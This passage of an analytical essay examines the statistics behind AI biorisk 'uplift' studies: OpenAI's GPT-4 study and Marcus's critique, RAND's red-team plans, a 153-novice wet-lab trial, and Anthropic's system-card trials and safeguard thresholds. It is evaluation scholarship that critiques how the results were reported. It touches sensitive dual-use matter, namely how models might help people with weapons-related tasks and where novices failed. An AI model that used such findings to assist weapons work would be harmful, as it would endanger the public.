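The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI tested each measure for each task in each group. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, which would lower the threshold to 0.001, although OpenAI does not give the number it used. At that threshold, the chance of one or more false alarms across all the tests stays below 5%.

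The correction makes real effects harder to detect. Each test compared about 25 people with 25 others. If the model's true effect on one task was about 0.7 standard deviations, the test had an 80% chance of finding a significant result at the 0.05 threshold, but only about a 24% chance at 0.001. For an 80% chance at 0.001, the true effect would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations.

OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, because it would not have had to correct for many tests. It does not specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both. The experts seem most likely, since their gain was more than three times as large.

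If it does, a reader can work out roughly how uncertain the gain was. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement. For a gain of 0.88 to be significant at 0.05 with 25 people on each side, the standard error must have been about 0.52 or less. The usual 95% interval would then run, at its widest, from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. An official who had read "at most a mild uplift" might be surprised that a gain of almost two points could have been compatible with the data.

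The correction changes only the threshold. The experts' answers were 0.88 points better on average however many other tests OpenAI ran.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI's paper should leave readers more worried than comforted. He mainly objects to its correction for multiple comparisons, which he says suits a study that tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis. In his view, OpenAI had an obvious main question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test. By testing the pieces separately and correcting for all of them, OpenAI turned a significant result into a null one, which Marcus suspects was an accident.

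He is largely right. Splitting accuracy into ten small comparisons loses the statistical power of the combined data, and the correction then requires stronger evidence from each comparison. The Bonferroni threshold is also stricter than necessary here, because the same people produced all the scores and the tests were therefore not independent. OpenAI concedes that its methods guard against false alarms, although missing a real danger may be worse.

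However, a single test needs no correction if the researchers chose it before seeing the data, and OpenAI does not say that it chose total accuracy in advance. The study also had two groups of participants, so even the simplest analysis involved two tests, and a cautious analyst would have used a threshold of 0.025 for each. The result in the footnote is therefore promising but not settled. Marcus seems to mostly agree, since he calls for a larger study of experts with one preregistered test, one that the researchers publicly commit to beforehand.

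Marcus's other arguments are weaker. OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, as a rough sign of a worrying answer. Marcus observes that among experts, the group with the model did better on all five tasks. He compares this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, and concludes that the result is significant "even by that crude measure".

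The five results came from the same people, so they are not independent the way coin flips are. If a few unusually able experts were assigned by chance to the model group, they would raise its score on every task. Suppose the model had no effect and people's scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for tests of related knowledge. The model group would then score higher on all five tasks about one time in six. With a perfect correlation, it would do so half the time. A colleague of Marcus's predicted a "massively significant" overall effect because nine of ten comparisons pointed the same way, but those comparisons overlap too, and the colleague had not run the analysis.

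Marcus also says that, on one interpretation, experts with the model were four times as likely to succeed at one of the tasks. Four of the 25 experts with the model scored at least 8 on that task, compared with one of the 25 without it. The risk ratio is 4, but its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 33. The gain is 12 percentage points, with an interval from about 6 points worse to 31 points better. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35. If one more expert without the model had scored at least 8, the risk ratio would have been 2.

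He chose this task after seeing the results for all of them, which the Bonferroni correction is meant to discourage. The data are compatible with a large benefit on that task, as he says, but also with no benefit.

Marcus adds that nobody can prove a null hypothesis. Researchers can still rule out every effect large enough to matter, as in an equivalence test, but OpenAI's study was too small for that. Marcus also says that even a small improvement might matter when the harm could be a pandemic. That point is about how small an effect has to be before it stops mattering, and it is a good reason not to call a gain "mild" before anyone has set that threshold.

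OpenAI's result also conflicts less with RAND's than the two announcements suggest. The gain among OpenAI's experts was about 10% of the full range of its scale, and the upper end of RAND's interval was also about 10% of its scale's range. The scales measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but RAND's data do not rule out a benefit as large as OpenAI observed. OpenAI's experts also had a model that did not refuse requests, which RAND's teams lacked.

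### From "no significant difference" to "risk is low"

RAND was the first to simplify its own result. In October 2023, an issue of its newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), covered the project's preliminary report and warned that attacks which once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with the help of AI. Three months later, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) gave the final results to the same newsletter's readers, whom it calls "policy people", and said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack".

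The study had found no significant difference between the scores of 12 plans. The newsletter left out the significance test and the sample size, and it replaced a finding about the quality of written plans with claims about what models can do and how much risk they pose. But it kept the warning that models were changing. The news site DailyAI gives the title of RAND's report as "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". In its catalogue, RAND wrote more carefully that the models "did not measurably change the risk". The word "measurably" might at least prompt a reader to ask how well the study could detect a change.

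OpenAI's result produced opposite headlines. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that GPT-4 posed "negligible additional risk" and was no riskier than online search. It reported all four gains in accuracy and completeness and noted that they were not significant, but it left out the footnote about total accuracy. It welcomed the study as a counter to alarmism about AI. Bloomberg, as Marcus quotes it, kept the words "at most". DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) emphasized the possible danger in its title, but said that it was not yet time to panic.

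Critics of the two studies also summarized the results as showing no effect. Walsh (2024) warned that both conclusions might be overstatements, since writing a plan or finding information is a long way from making a weapon. Yet he wrote that both teams had concluded that a chatbot "did not give users an edge". Marcus, who objected strongly to this treatment of OpenAI's data, described RAND's study as "a RAND study claiming no effect".

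Walsh also explains that with many more participants, the same differences in score could have been significant. That is right for OpenAI's study, but in RAND's, the teams with a model scored lower, so the same difference, if significant, would have meant that the models made plans worse. An official who hears "it was only the small sample" about the RAND study could easily imagine a hidden benefit, though there is no sign of one in the scores. A better warning is that the sample was too small to rule out a benefit.

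Researchers' summary tables condense the results further. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists both studies as finding "no statistically significant uplift". It gives RAND's sample as 45 people and describes OpenAI's as more than twice as large. But RAND's researchers scored teams rather than individuals, and the main comparison included only 12 teams, so OpenAI had about eight times as many separate results. The paper also states that every study comparing models with the internet found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND's estimate was a decrease.

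In a similar table from July 2026, Gupta and colleagues list 15 teams beside RAND's p-value of 0.64, which came from 12 teams. Their entry for OpenAI is more informative. They describe the uplift as at most mild and not significant "after correction", so a careful reader can tell there is something to look up.

At least one government agency drew on RAND's work. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, to study AI models that anyone can download. The *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's July 2024 report states that no current models "offer uplift on these tasks" beyond what the internet provides. The tasks involved chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, and neither RAND nor OpenAI had tested the other three.

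NTIA cites the RAND study four times in the same discussion, but not for that sentence. The sentence's only note gives a possible counterexample, a Google system that predicts the shapes of proteins. One of the RAND citations supports a more cautious statement a few paragraphs earlier, that it "remains unclear" how the information from open models compares with what people can find through search engines. A legislator's aide could quote either sentence and correctly attribute it to NTIA.

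The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that NTIA advised monitoring the risks of open models rather than restricting them immediately. The agency also weighed other dangers and the benefits of openness, so the null results may have contributed little to that advice. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence and compare it with thresholds set in advance, which neither of the January studies had been able to do.

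In December 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey argue the opposite of the newsletter's message and warn that flawed safety assessments can create a false sense of security. Gupta and colleagues list a 2026 study, done on computers rather than in a laboratory, in which newer models made 57 novices about four times as accurate. Neither publication shows that RAND was wrong about the models of summer 2023. Mouton and colleagues had said they could not tell how far those models were from being useful to an attacker, or whether the next generation would be useful.

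## The wet-lab trial of 153 novices

RAND and OpenAI scored written plans and answers without asking anyone to do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial that did require laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the result the following February. Almost equal numbers of people succeeded with and without language models. So few succeeded that the trial rules out a large gain in percentage points but not a doubling of the success rate.

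### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

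Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together, the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate. They told participants what to achieve but not how to do it.

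The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Refusals are therefore less likely to explain a null result here than in RAND's study. The researchers blocked language models on the internet group's computers, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of that group's 76 participants later reported occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

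Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who judged and analyzed their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before anyone assessed them.

The researchers registered their main outcome in advance as success at all three "core" tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production). They later lowered the standard for virus production and replaced the planned significance test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favor one answer. That matters because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication.

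### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers' one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.76, and an ordinary two-sided test gives 0.75.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference (Newcombe's method) runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. The risk ratio is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

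The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a gain of 21.6 points. The result excludes a gain that large. Only four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which would be practically impossible if the models had raised the success rate to 40%. The outcome also surprised the experts and practiced forecasters surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

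The interval extends to a gain of 7 points, so an official who would act only on a gain of 10 points or more could treat the result as evidence of no important effect, at least for novices like these using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. An official who would act on a gain of 5 points could not draw that conclusion.

The risk ratio is less reassuring because its interval includes the planned 2.15-fold increase (40.4 divided by 18.8). A doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% is compatible with both intervals.

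### Why the two scales disagree

When few people succeed, even a large relative increase adds only a few percentage points. The table applies the planned 2.15-fold increase to different starting success rates.

| Success rate without models | Rate after a 2.15-fold increase | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | 40.4% | 21.6 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 14.2% | 7.6 |
| 5% | 10.8% | 5.8 |
| 2% | 4.3% | 2.3 |

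The trial does not exclude a 2.15-fold increase, even though the 7.6-point gain in the second row is just outside the interval for the difference. That gain is calculated from the 6.6% rate, which is an estimate from five successes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If it is 5%, a 2.15-fold increase adds 5.8 points, which is inside the interval.

The better scale depends on the official's question. If the question is how many more people would succeed at these tasks under these conditions, the answer is at most about seven in every hundred who try. But a real project would be harder than five separate exercises in an equipped laboratory, and far fewer than 6.6% of novices might manage it unaided. Seven extra successes per hundred would then be an enormous increase, so the limit on the ratio may be more informative, though nobody knows whether the ratio would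 be the same for a harder project. A briefing that gives only one of the two intervals will make the result sound either too reassuring or too alarming.

### How much power was left

The trial also lost much of its power because the success rates were low. At the planned rates, a trial of 150 people would have had a 90% chance of a significant result. Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the internet group's actual success rate and got 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3.

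The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups. If the success rate is 6.6% without the models, an odds ratio of 2 means a rate of about 12% with them, and an odds ratio of 3 means about 17%. The researchers' power figures are probably too high. With Fisher's exact test, the power is about 23% for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for an odds ratio of 3. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the models would have had to raise the success rate to about 21%, more than three times the rate without them.

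Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the result would have been significant only if at least 13 in the model group had succeeded. If ten had succeeded, roughly double the internet group's rate, the researchers would still have reported a null result. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling would need at least 250 people in each group.

The result is about 2.5 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they doubled the success rate. This is weak evidence against a doubling, about as weak as an estimate of exactly zero would have been in the invented study of 40 people.

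Chance also had more influence than the number of participants suggests, because the same few people tended to succeed at every task. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, about one person in the internet group would have completed all three core tasks, but five did. If random assignment had put one of those five in the model group, five people might have completed all three tasks with models and four without.

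### Five people against five

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, shows how little a much smaller study can establish. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, and five could use only the internet. Each person could try twice.

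| Measure | With the model | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +40 (−16 to +73) |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +20 (−31 to +60) |
| Final test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +20 (−32 to +60) |

The intervals come from Newcombe's method. On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one person in the internet group (p = 0.52). A press officer could truthfully write "AI triples success" or "no significant difference", but neither would help an official. With one success in the internet group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five people with the model had succeeded.

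The researchers acknowledge that the study was underpowered and write that its results are consistent with uplift. The results are equally consistent with no uplift, or with the model making people worse at the task.

The pilot also differed from the larger trial because most people could finish the procedure without a model, partly because an expert helped anyone who got stuck. This left less room for the model to make a difference. The researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, but the trial of 153 novices shows that almost nobody with a model may complete them either. A task that about half the comparison group can finish usually leaves more room to see a change.

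The pilot was more useful for what the observers saw. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Observers can find a problem like that with ten people, even though ten is too few to measure how much it matters.

### The evidence for a modest benefit

Hong and colleagues conclude that models "did not substantially increase" completion but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". The claim of a modest benefit depends on secondary results.

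| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 of 77 | 59 of 76 | +4 (−9 to +17) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | +14 (−2 to +28) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | −3 (−15 to +9) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
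| Virus production | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | +6 (−5 to +18) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | +4 (−6 to +13) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The strongest evidence is for cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average (interval 1 to 11 days), counting those who never succeeded as still trying when the study ended.

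Several things weaken this evidence. The statistically significant result leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, so it no longer compares the full randomly assigned groups. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks they had named as secondary outcomes would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and even the p-value of 0.025 would not have met it. They argued that a correction would be too strict because each task measures a separate skill. That is reasonable for someone interested only in cell culture, but less so for someone looking for any sign of benefit. In their discussion, they write that access to models "did improve" cell culture performance, which is a firmer claim than the p-value of 0.06 for the full groups supports.

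The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people reached them with models than without. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps overlap, like the five task results that Marcus compared to coin tosses. Nobody can reach a later step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that gets ahead early will often stay ahead. The count also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. The groups were level on the intermediate goal for virus production that the researchers had registered in advance, which 13.0% reached with models and 13.2% without.

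A better analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. These probabilities count any benefit above zero, including one too small to matter.

### What the 1.42 estimate means

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

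The Bayesian model assumes that people differ in skill and that the effects of access on different tasks are related, so strong evidence about one task influences the estimates for the others. For all three core tasks together, it gives a risk ratio of 1.32 (credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate rose without any extra successes, because the group with access did better on other measures, especially cell culture.

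Pooling evidence in this way is sensible with only nine successes, but the estimate depends on the assumption that the effects are related. Cloning gives some reason to doubt that assumption, since the models seem to have been much worse at helping with it. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, using a standard check of which statistical model best predicted the data. The estimate is useful as a best guess, but it is weaker evidence than a result from an analysis they had committed to in advance.

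The credible interval for the typical task and the confidence interval for the main result happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62. The first is for a hypothetical single task and the second is for completing all three core tasks, so a briefing that quotes "up to 2.62 times" should specify which result the figure refers to.

"No benefit shown" accurately describes the main result. "Modest benefit" is a fair best guess about individual laboratory skills, especially cell culture. But "modest" describes the middle of the range of plausible effects, and someone worried about a rare catastrophe will care more about the top. Small gains can also compound. If a tool improves the chance of success by 25% at each of three stages, the chance of completing all three nearly doubles. The trial found no sign of such a gain, but it could not exclude one.

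### Three summaries of the same trial

In its summary for general readers, Active Site reports the main result correctly and warns that the intervals are wide. But it gives the range of uplift as 0.69 to 2.4 and calls this a confidence interval, when it is the credible interval from the later Bayesian analysis. The confidence interval for the registered outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a reader would think the trial was more precise than it was.

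The summary also reports that the model group was ahead on 16 of 17 steps, but the paper reports 21 of 22. The summary says individual tasks are more informative because their success rates were "closer to ~50%", but this was true only of cell culture. In three of the other four tasks, fewer than one person in five succeeded.

*From Protocol to Pipette (2026)*, an outside commentary, also gets the main result right, but it calls the participants "153 undergrads" when about a fifth were not. More seriously, it presents the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The estimate is for success at a whole task, and the researchers analyzed progress through the steps separately. A reader could conclude that models help people get 40% further, which nobody measured.

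METR's post, by a researcher who helped run the trial, describes the findings most accurately. It reports signs that models helped with individual steps, but no significant effect on completing all three core tasks. The researcher considers the result very informative, partly because it established how well novices do without models, and expects this baseline to make a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a future trial easier to interpret. The trial did show that the planners' 18.8% baseline was much too high, but an estimate based on five successes is still rough. The post doesn't mention that the trial had little power to detect a doubling of the baseline rate.

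None of the three gives the interval for the difference, which runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better. That interval would have been the most useful figure for an official with a threshold in percentage points.

### Why the models did not help more

The planners had expected the models to make the greatest difference in cloning.

| Core task | Planned success, internet only | Planned success, with models | Actual success, internet only | Actual success, with models |
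|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

Cloning and virus production were far harder than expected, which brought the trial close to a floor effect. The trial had no third group given help known to work, such as an expert tutor, so nobody can tell whether any form of help would have enabled many more novices to finish in eight weeks.

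Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory knowledge is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

Novices may also not have known how to get good answers. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. Hong and colleagues estimate that a typical step up in use (one standard deviation) went with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. They report that heavier users did not do better and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but this result, too, is inconclusive.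 Participants also chose how much to use the models, so even a clear link would not have shown that heavier use caused success.

The models' advice was also often wrong. Hong and colleagues noticed this in the cloning transcripts, and in November 2026 RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio published a closer look by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* examined one decision that came before the hands-on work. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. This required reading and reasoning, so a language model should have been able to help.

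The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having requested the right ones, even though many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. Because only 12 went on to succeed, this count made it look as though most of the failures were due to poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt.

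| People in the model group | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Could have succeeded with their choices | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan, so hands-on skill was also an obstacle.

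People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the 41% does not mean that four in ten of the others would have succeeded with better advice. The estimate is also imprecise, because with only 29 people the interval runs from about 26% to 59%. These counts cover only the model group, so they help explain its failures but do not show whether the internet group made better choices.

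The reanalysis changes what an official should take from the null result. If hands-on skill were the only obstacle, improving the written advice would make little difference, and the result might apply to several generations of models. But developers can fix wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, which is an optimistic assumption, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12.

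That calculation covers one task, and only another trial can show whether novices would do better with newer models. No one appears to have published a repeat by early December 2026. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the study, and METR's post proposed running such trials every six months. But in November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Even in the 2025 trial, participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 only for the last 16 days and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five.

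## Company release trials and the standard of "ruling out" a risk

A developer with a release date cannot wait for an eight-week laboratory trial. Some companies instead run a small uplift trial on paper, in which people spend a few days writing a plan or protocol with or without the new model, and specialists grade the results. The companies consider these grades alongside automated tests and red-teaming when choosing safeguards, then summarize the evidence in a system card, the safety report that comes with a model.

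Few companies have published such trials. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared seven developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The comparison listed one trial for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study 18 months earlier, so the comparison presumably covers only newer models. Anthropic is the easiest company to criticize because it has published the most detail.

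### Claude Opus 4 and the line at 2.8

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes a trial with 8 to 10 people in each group. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards, either Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

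Anthropic wanted to know whether either model needed the stronger safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 adds filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

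Anthropic measured uplift as the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. It judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

| Group | Average score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

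Both ratios are below 2.8. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for ASL-3, but that Opus 4 was too close to rule it out.

Anthropic does not define the ± figures in its account of the trial. They could be standard deviations (the spread of individual scores), standard errors (the uncertainty in each average) or the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals.

The result would be most reassuring if the 13-point figures were standard deviations. With ten people in each group, each average would then have a standard error of 13/√10, or 4.1 points. The uncertainty in a ratio depends on the size of each error relative to its average, which is 4.1/25, or 0.164, for the control group and 4.1/63, or 0.065, for the Opus 4 group. Together they give √(0.164² + 0.065²), or 0.177. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by *e*^(1.96 × 0.177), or 1.41, gives a 95% interval from 1.8 to 3.6. The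 estimate of 2.5 is below the 2.8 line, but the interval extends well past it.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group, because its average is so low. If three of its ten members had each scored ten points lower, the ratio would have been 2.9, above the threshold, even with no change in the Opus 4 group's scores. If a model's true ratio were 3.2, a trial this size would still give an estimate below 2.8 about one time in five.

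The same calculation gives wider intervals if the ± figures mean something else.

| Meaning of the ± figures | 95% interval for Opus 4 | 95% interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (ten people per group) | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Half-widths of 95% intervals | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard errors | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

These are approximations, and a more exact method for ratios (Fieller's) gives higher upper limits. For Opus 4, every version of the interval includes 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as safely below that threshold. For Sonnet 4, the trial rules out a ratio of 2.8 only if the figures are standard deviations. Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was weaker, including Deloitte's red-teaming. However, it ran the trial on an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one.

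The trial could not have produced a ratio of 5, where the line was set. Nobody can score more than 100%, so with a control average of 25%, the highest possible ratio was 4. Anthropic's alternative line, a gain of 80 percentage points, could not be reached either, because the largest possible gain was 75. An official who hears that Opus 4 reached "only half the danger level" should know that even perfect plans would not have reached it.

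### Claude Opus 4.5: 1.97 against a line of 2

For Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, Anthropic asked whether the model needed ASL-4, a stricter level for models that could substantially help a state weapons program. People with doctoral-level expertise had four days to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Anthropic registered two warning thresholds in advance: a ratio above 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, among people with the model. Any one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

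The ratio was 1.97, and the average number of critical failures was 5.8. Anthropic reported that the model stayed below the threshold and decided that the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

The written results give no group sizes or measure of spread, so readers could not calculate an interval. Anthropic reported in a later system card that ten people had the model and 11 did not. If scores varied as much as in the most reassuring version of the Opus 4 trial, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.5. Without knowing the spread, a reader can still tell that the trial did not exclude a ratio of 2, because excluding it would have required a standard deviation of less than one percentage point in the control group's scores. The ratio would have reached 2 if one person in that group had scored about six points lower.

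Anthropic called its thresholds "highly conservative" because even a protocol that crossed them would probably fail, and because the ability to write a protocol may be weak evidence of the ability to carry it out. That is a reasonable argument for tolerating a result near the threshold, but it depends on a judgment about the task. The statistics show only that the true ratio could easily have been above or below 2.

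### Claude Mythos Preview and a new line

In the trial for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026), 12 doctoral-level biologists used that model, ten used the older Opus 4.6 and six used only the internet. Those with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6.

An average of 4.3 failures would have met the Opus 4.5 threshold of 4.5. But Anthropic now set the threshold for "notable" performance at fewer than 1.8 failures, which Mythos Preview did not reach. It explained that the task involved a known, published protocol, and it treated the trial as evidence about known weapons, not about the help a state program might get. Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might update the threshold. Still, it does not say whether it chose the new one before seeing the results, and regulators discourage changing a margin afterward.

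The change probably did not weaken the safeguards. Anthropic applied strong filters to Mythos Preview anyway and did not release the model to the general public. But an official who sees "below the line" in both cards could miss that the model had improved enough to cross the old line.

Anthropic gives no measure of spread in the text, but reports that the best protocol had two critical failures and that all but two participants had at least four. The widest spread consistent with those figures gives a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 5.9 for the average. The trial therefore rules out an average as low as 1.8 for people like these, but it doesn't show whether the true average is above or below the old threshold.

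In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have counted a plan as notable if graders found it credible, substantially improved by the model and distinguishable from the results of earlier models. None of the ten plans qualified, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

### Newer cards, with fewer comparisons

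The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a chemistry trial with seven chemists who had the model and three who did not. It reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no scores, ratio or p-value, so "significant" may not mean statistically significant. The result could have been statistically significant, since a rank-based test would give a p-value of 0.017 if all seven had outscored all three, but readers cannot check this without the scores.

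Another exercise compared three teams that included plant-disease specialists with three teams of general biologists. All six had the model, and two of the generalist teams beat every specialist team. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But even if one kind of team had taken the top three places, the p-value would have been 0.10, so the exercise could not have shown a significant difference. No team worked without the model either, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have beaten the generalists unaided. Reading a null result as "no difference" is a common mistake, but in this case it makes the model look more dangerous.

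Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists scored slightly higher, and Anthropic concluded that the model largely closes the gap. With so few teams, no ranking could have given a p-value below 0.20.

The Mythos 5.1 card relies more on expert ratings than on comparisons with a control group. Three chemistry experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two compared it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls below the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. But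 it objects that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. These are guesses, because the participants never tried the exercises without the model. The wet-lab trial gave little support to similar guesses by its internet-only group. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the threshold but wants to know what kind of higher number would have counted as crossing it.

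### Two burdens of proof

A company could use a prove-harm standard, adding safeguards only after a study shows important uplift. Or it could use a rule-out standard, adding safeguards unless the evidence excludes important uplift, as in a non-inferiority trial of a drug.

Even on the most reassuring version of the Opus 4 trial's interval, 1.8 to 3.6, the model improved people's plans, but the trial did not establish whether the ratio was above 2.8. The rule-out standard would have required new safeguards because a ratio above 2.8 was still plausible, whereas the prove-harm standard would have required none.

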